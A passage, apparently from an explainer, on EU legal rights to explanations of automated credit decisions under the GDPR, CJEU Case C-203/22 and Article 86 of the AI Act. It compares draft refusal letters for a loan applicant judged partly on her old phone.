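The applicant may also have a legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this rule in Case C-203/22, an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract. It connected the rule with the customer's right to contest the decision, which she can't exercise properly without knowing how the company reached it.

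A company may object that an explanation would reveal its trade secrets. It must then submit the information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation where other EU law doesn't already provide one. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer decides after looking at a model's score.

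The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The Act originally set it at 2 August 2026. According to the *National Law Review*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so an applicant could argue that its date has not moved. A lender could reply that the right depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and that these have been postponed too.

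Neither law requires an explanation to resemble one a person would give. Article 86, like the judgment, implies that the explanation must be faithful and comprehensible, because it has to be clear and cannot invent a role for the system. The right to contest a decision implies that the explanation must also be useful to a particular reader, the person affected, for the task of contesting the decision.

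A would fail because it conceals the phone, and B would be hard for many applicants to follow. C is clear and true, but it omits the lender's use of the applicant's debt and credit history, which the judgment requires the lender to disclose. A better letter might read: "We considered your debt, your credit history and your phone. The old phone was enough for a refusal. With a newer one, and everything else the same, we would have approved the loan."

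The applicant could use this letter to correct a mistake about her phone or to apply again with a newer one. If she wanted to argue that lenders should not consider phones at all, she would also need to know why this lender does, and neither the judgment nor Article 86 clearly requires the lender to tell her.
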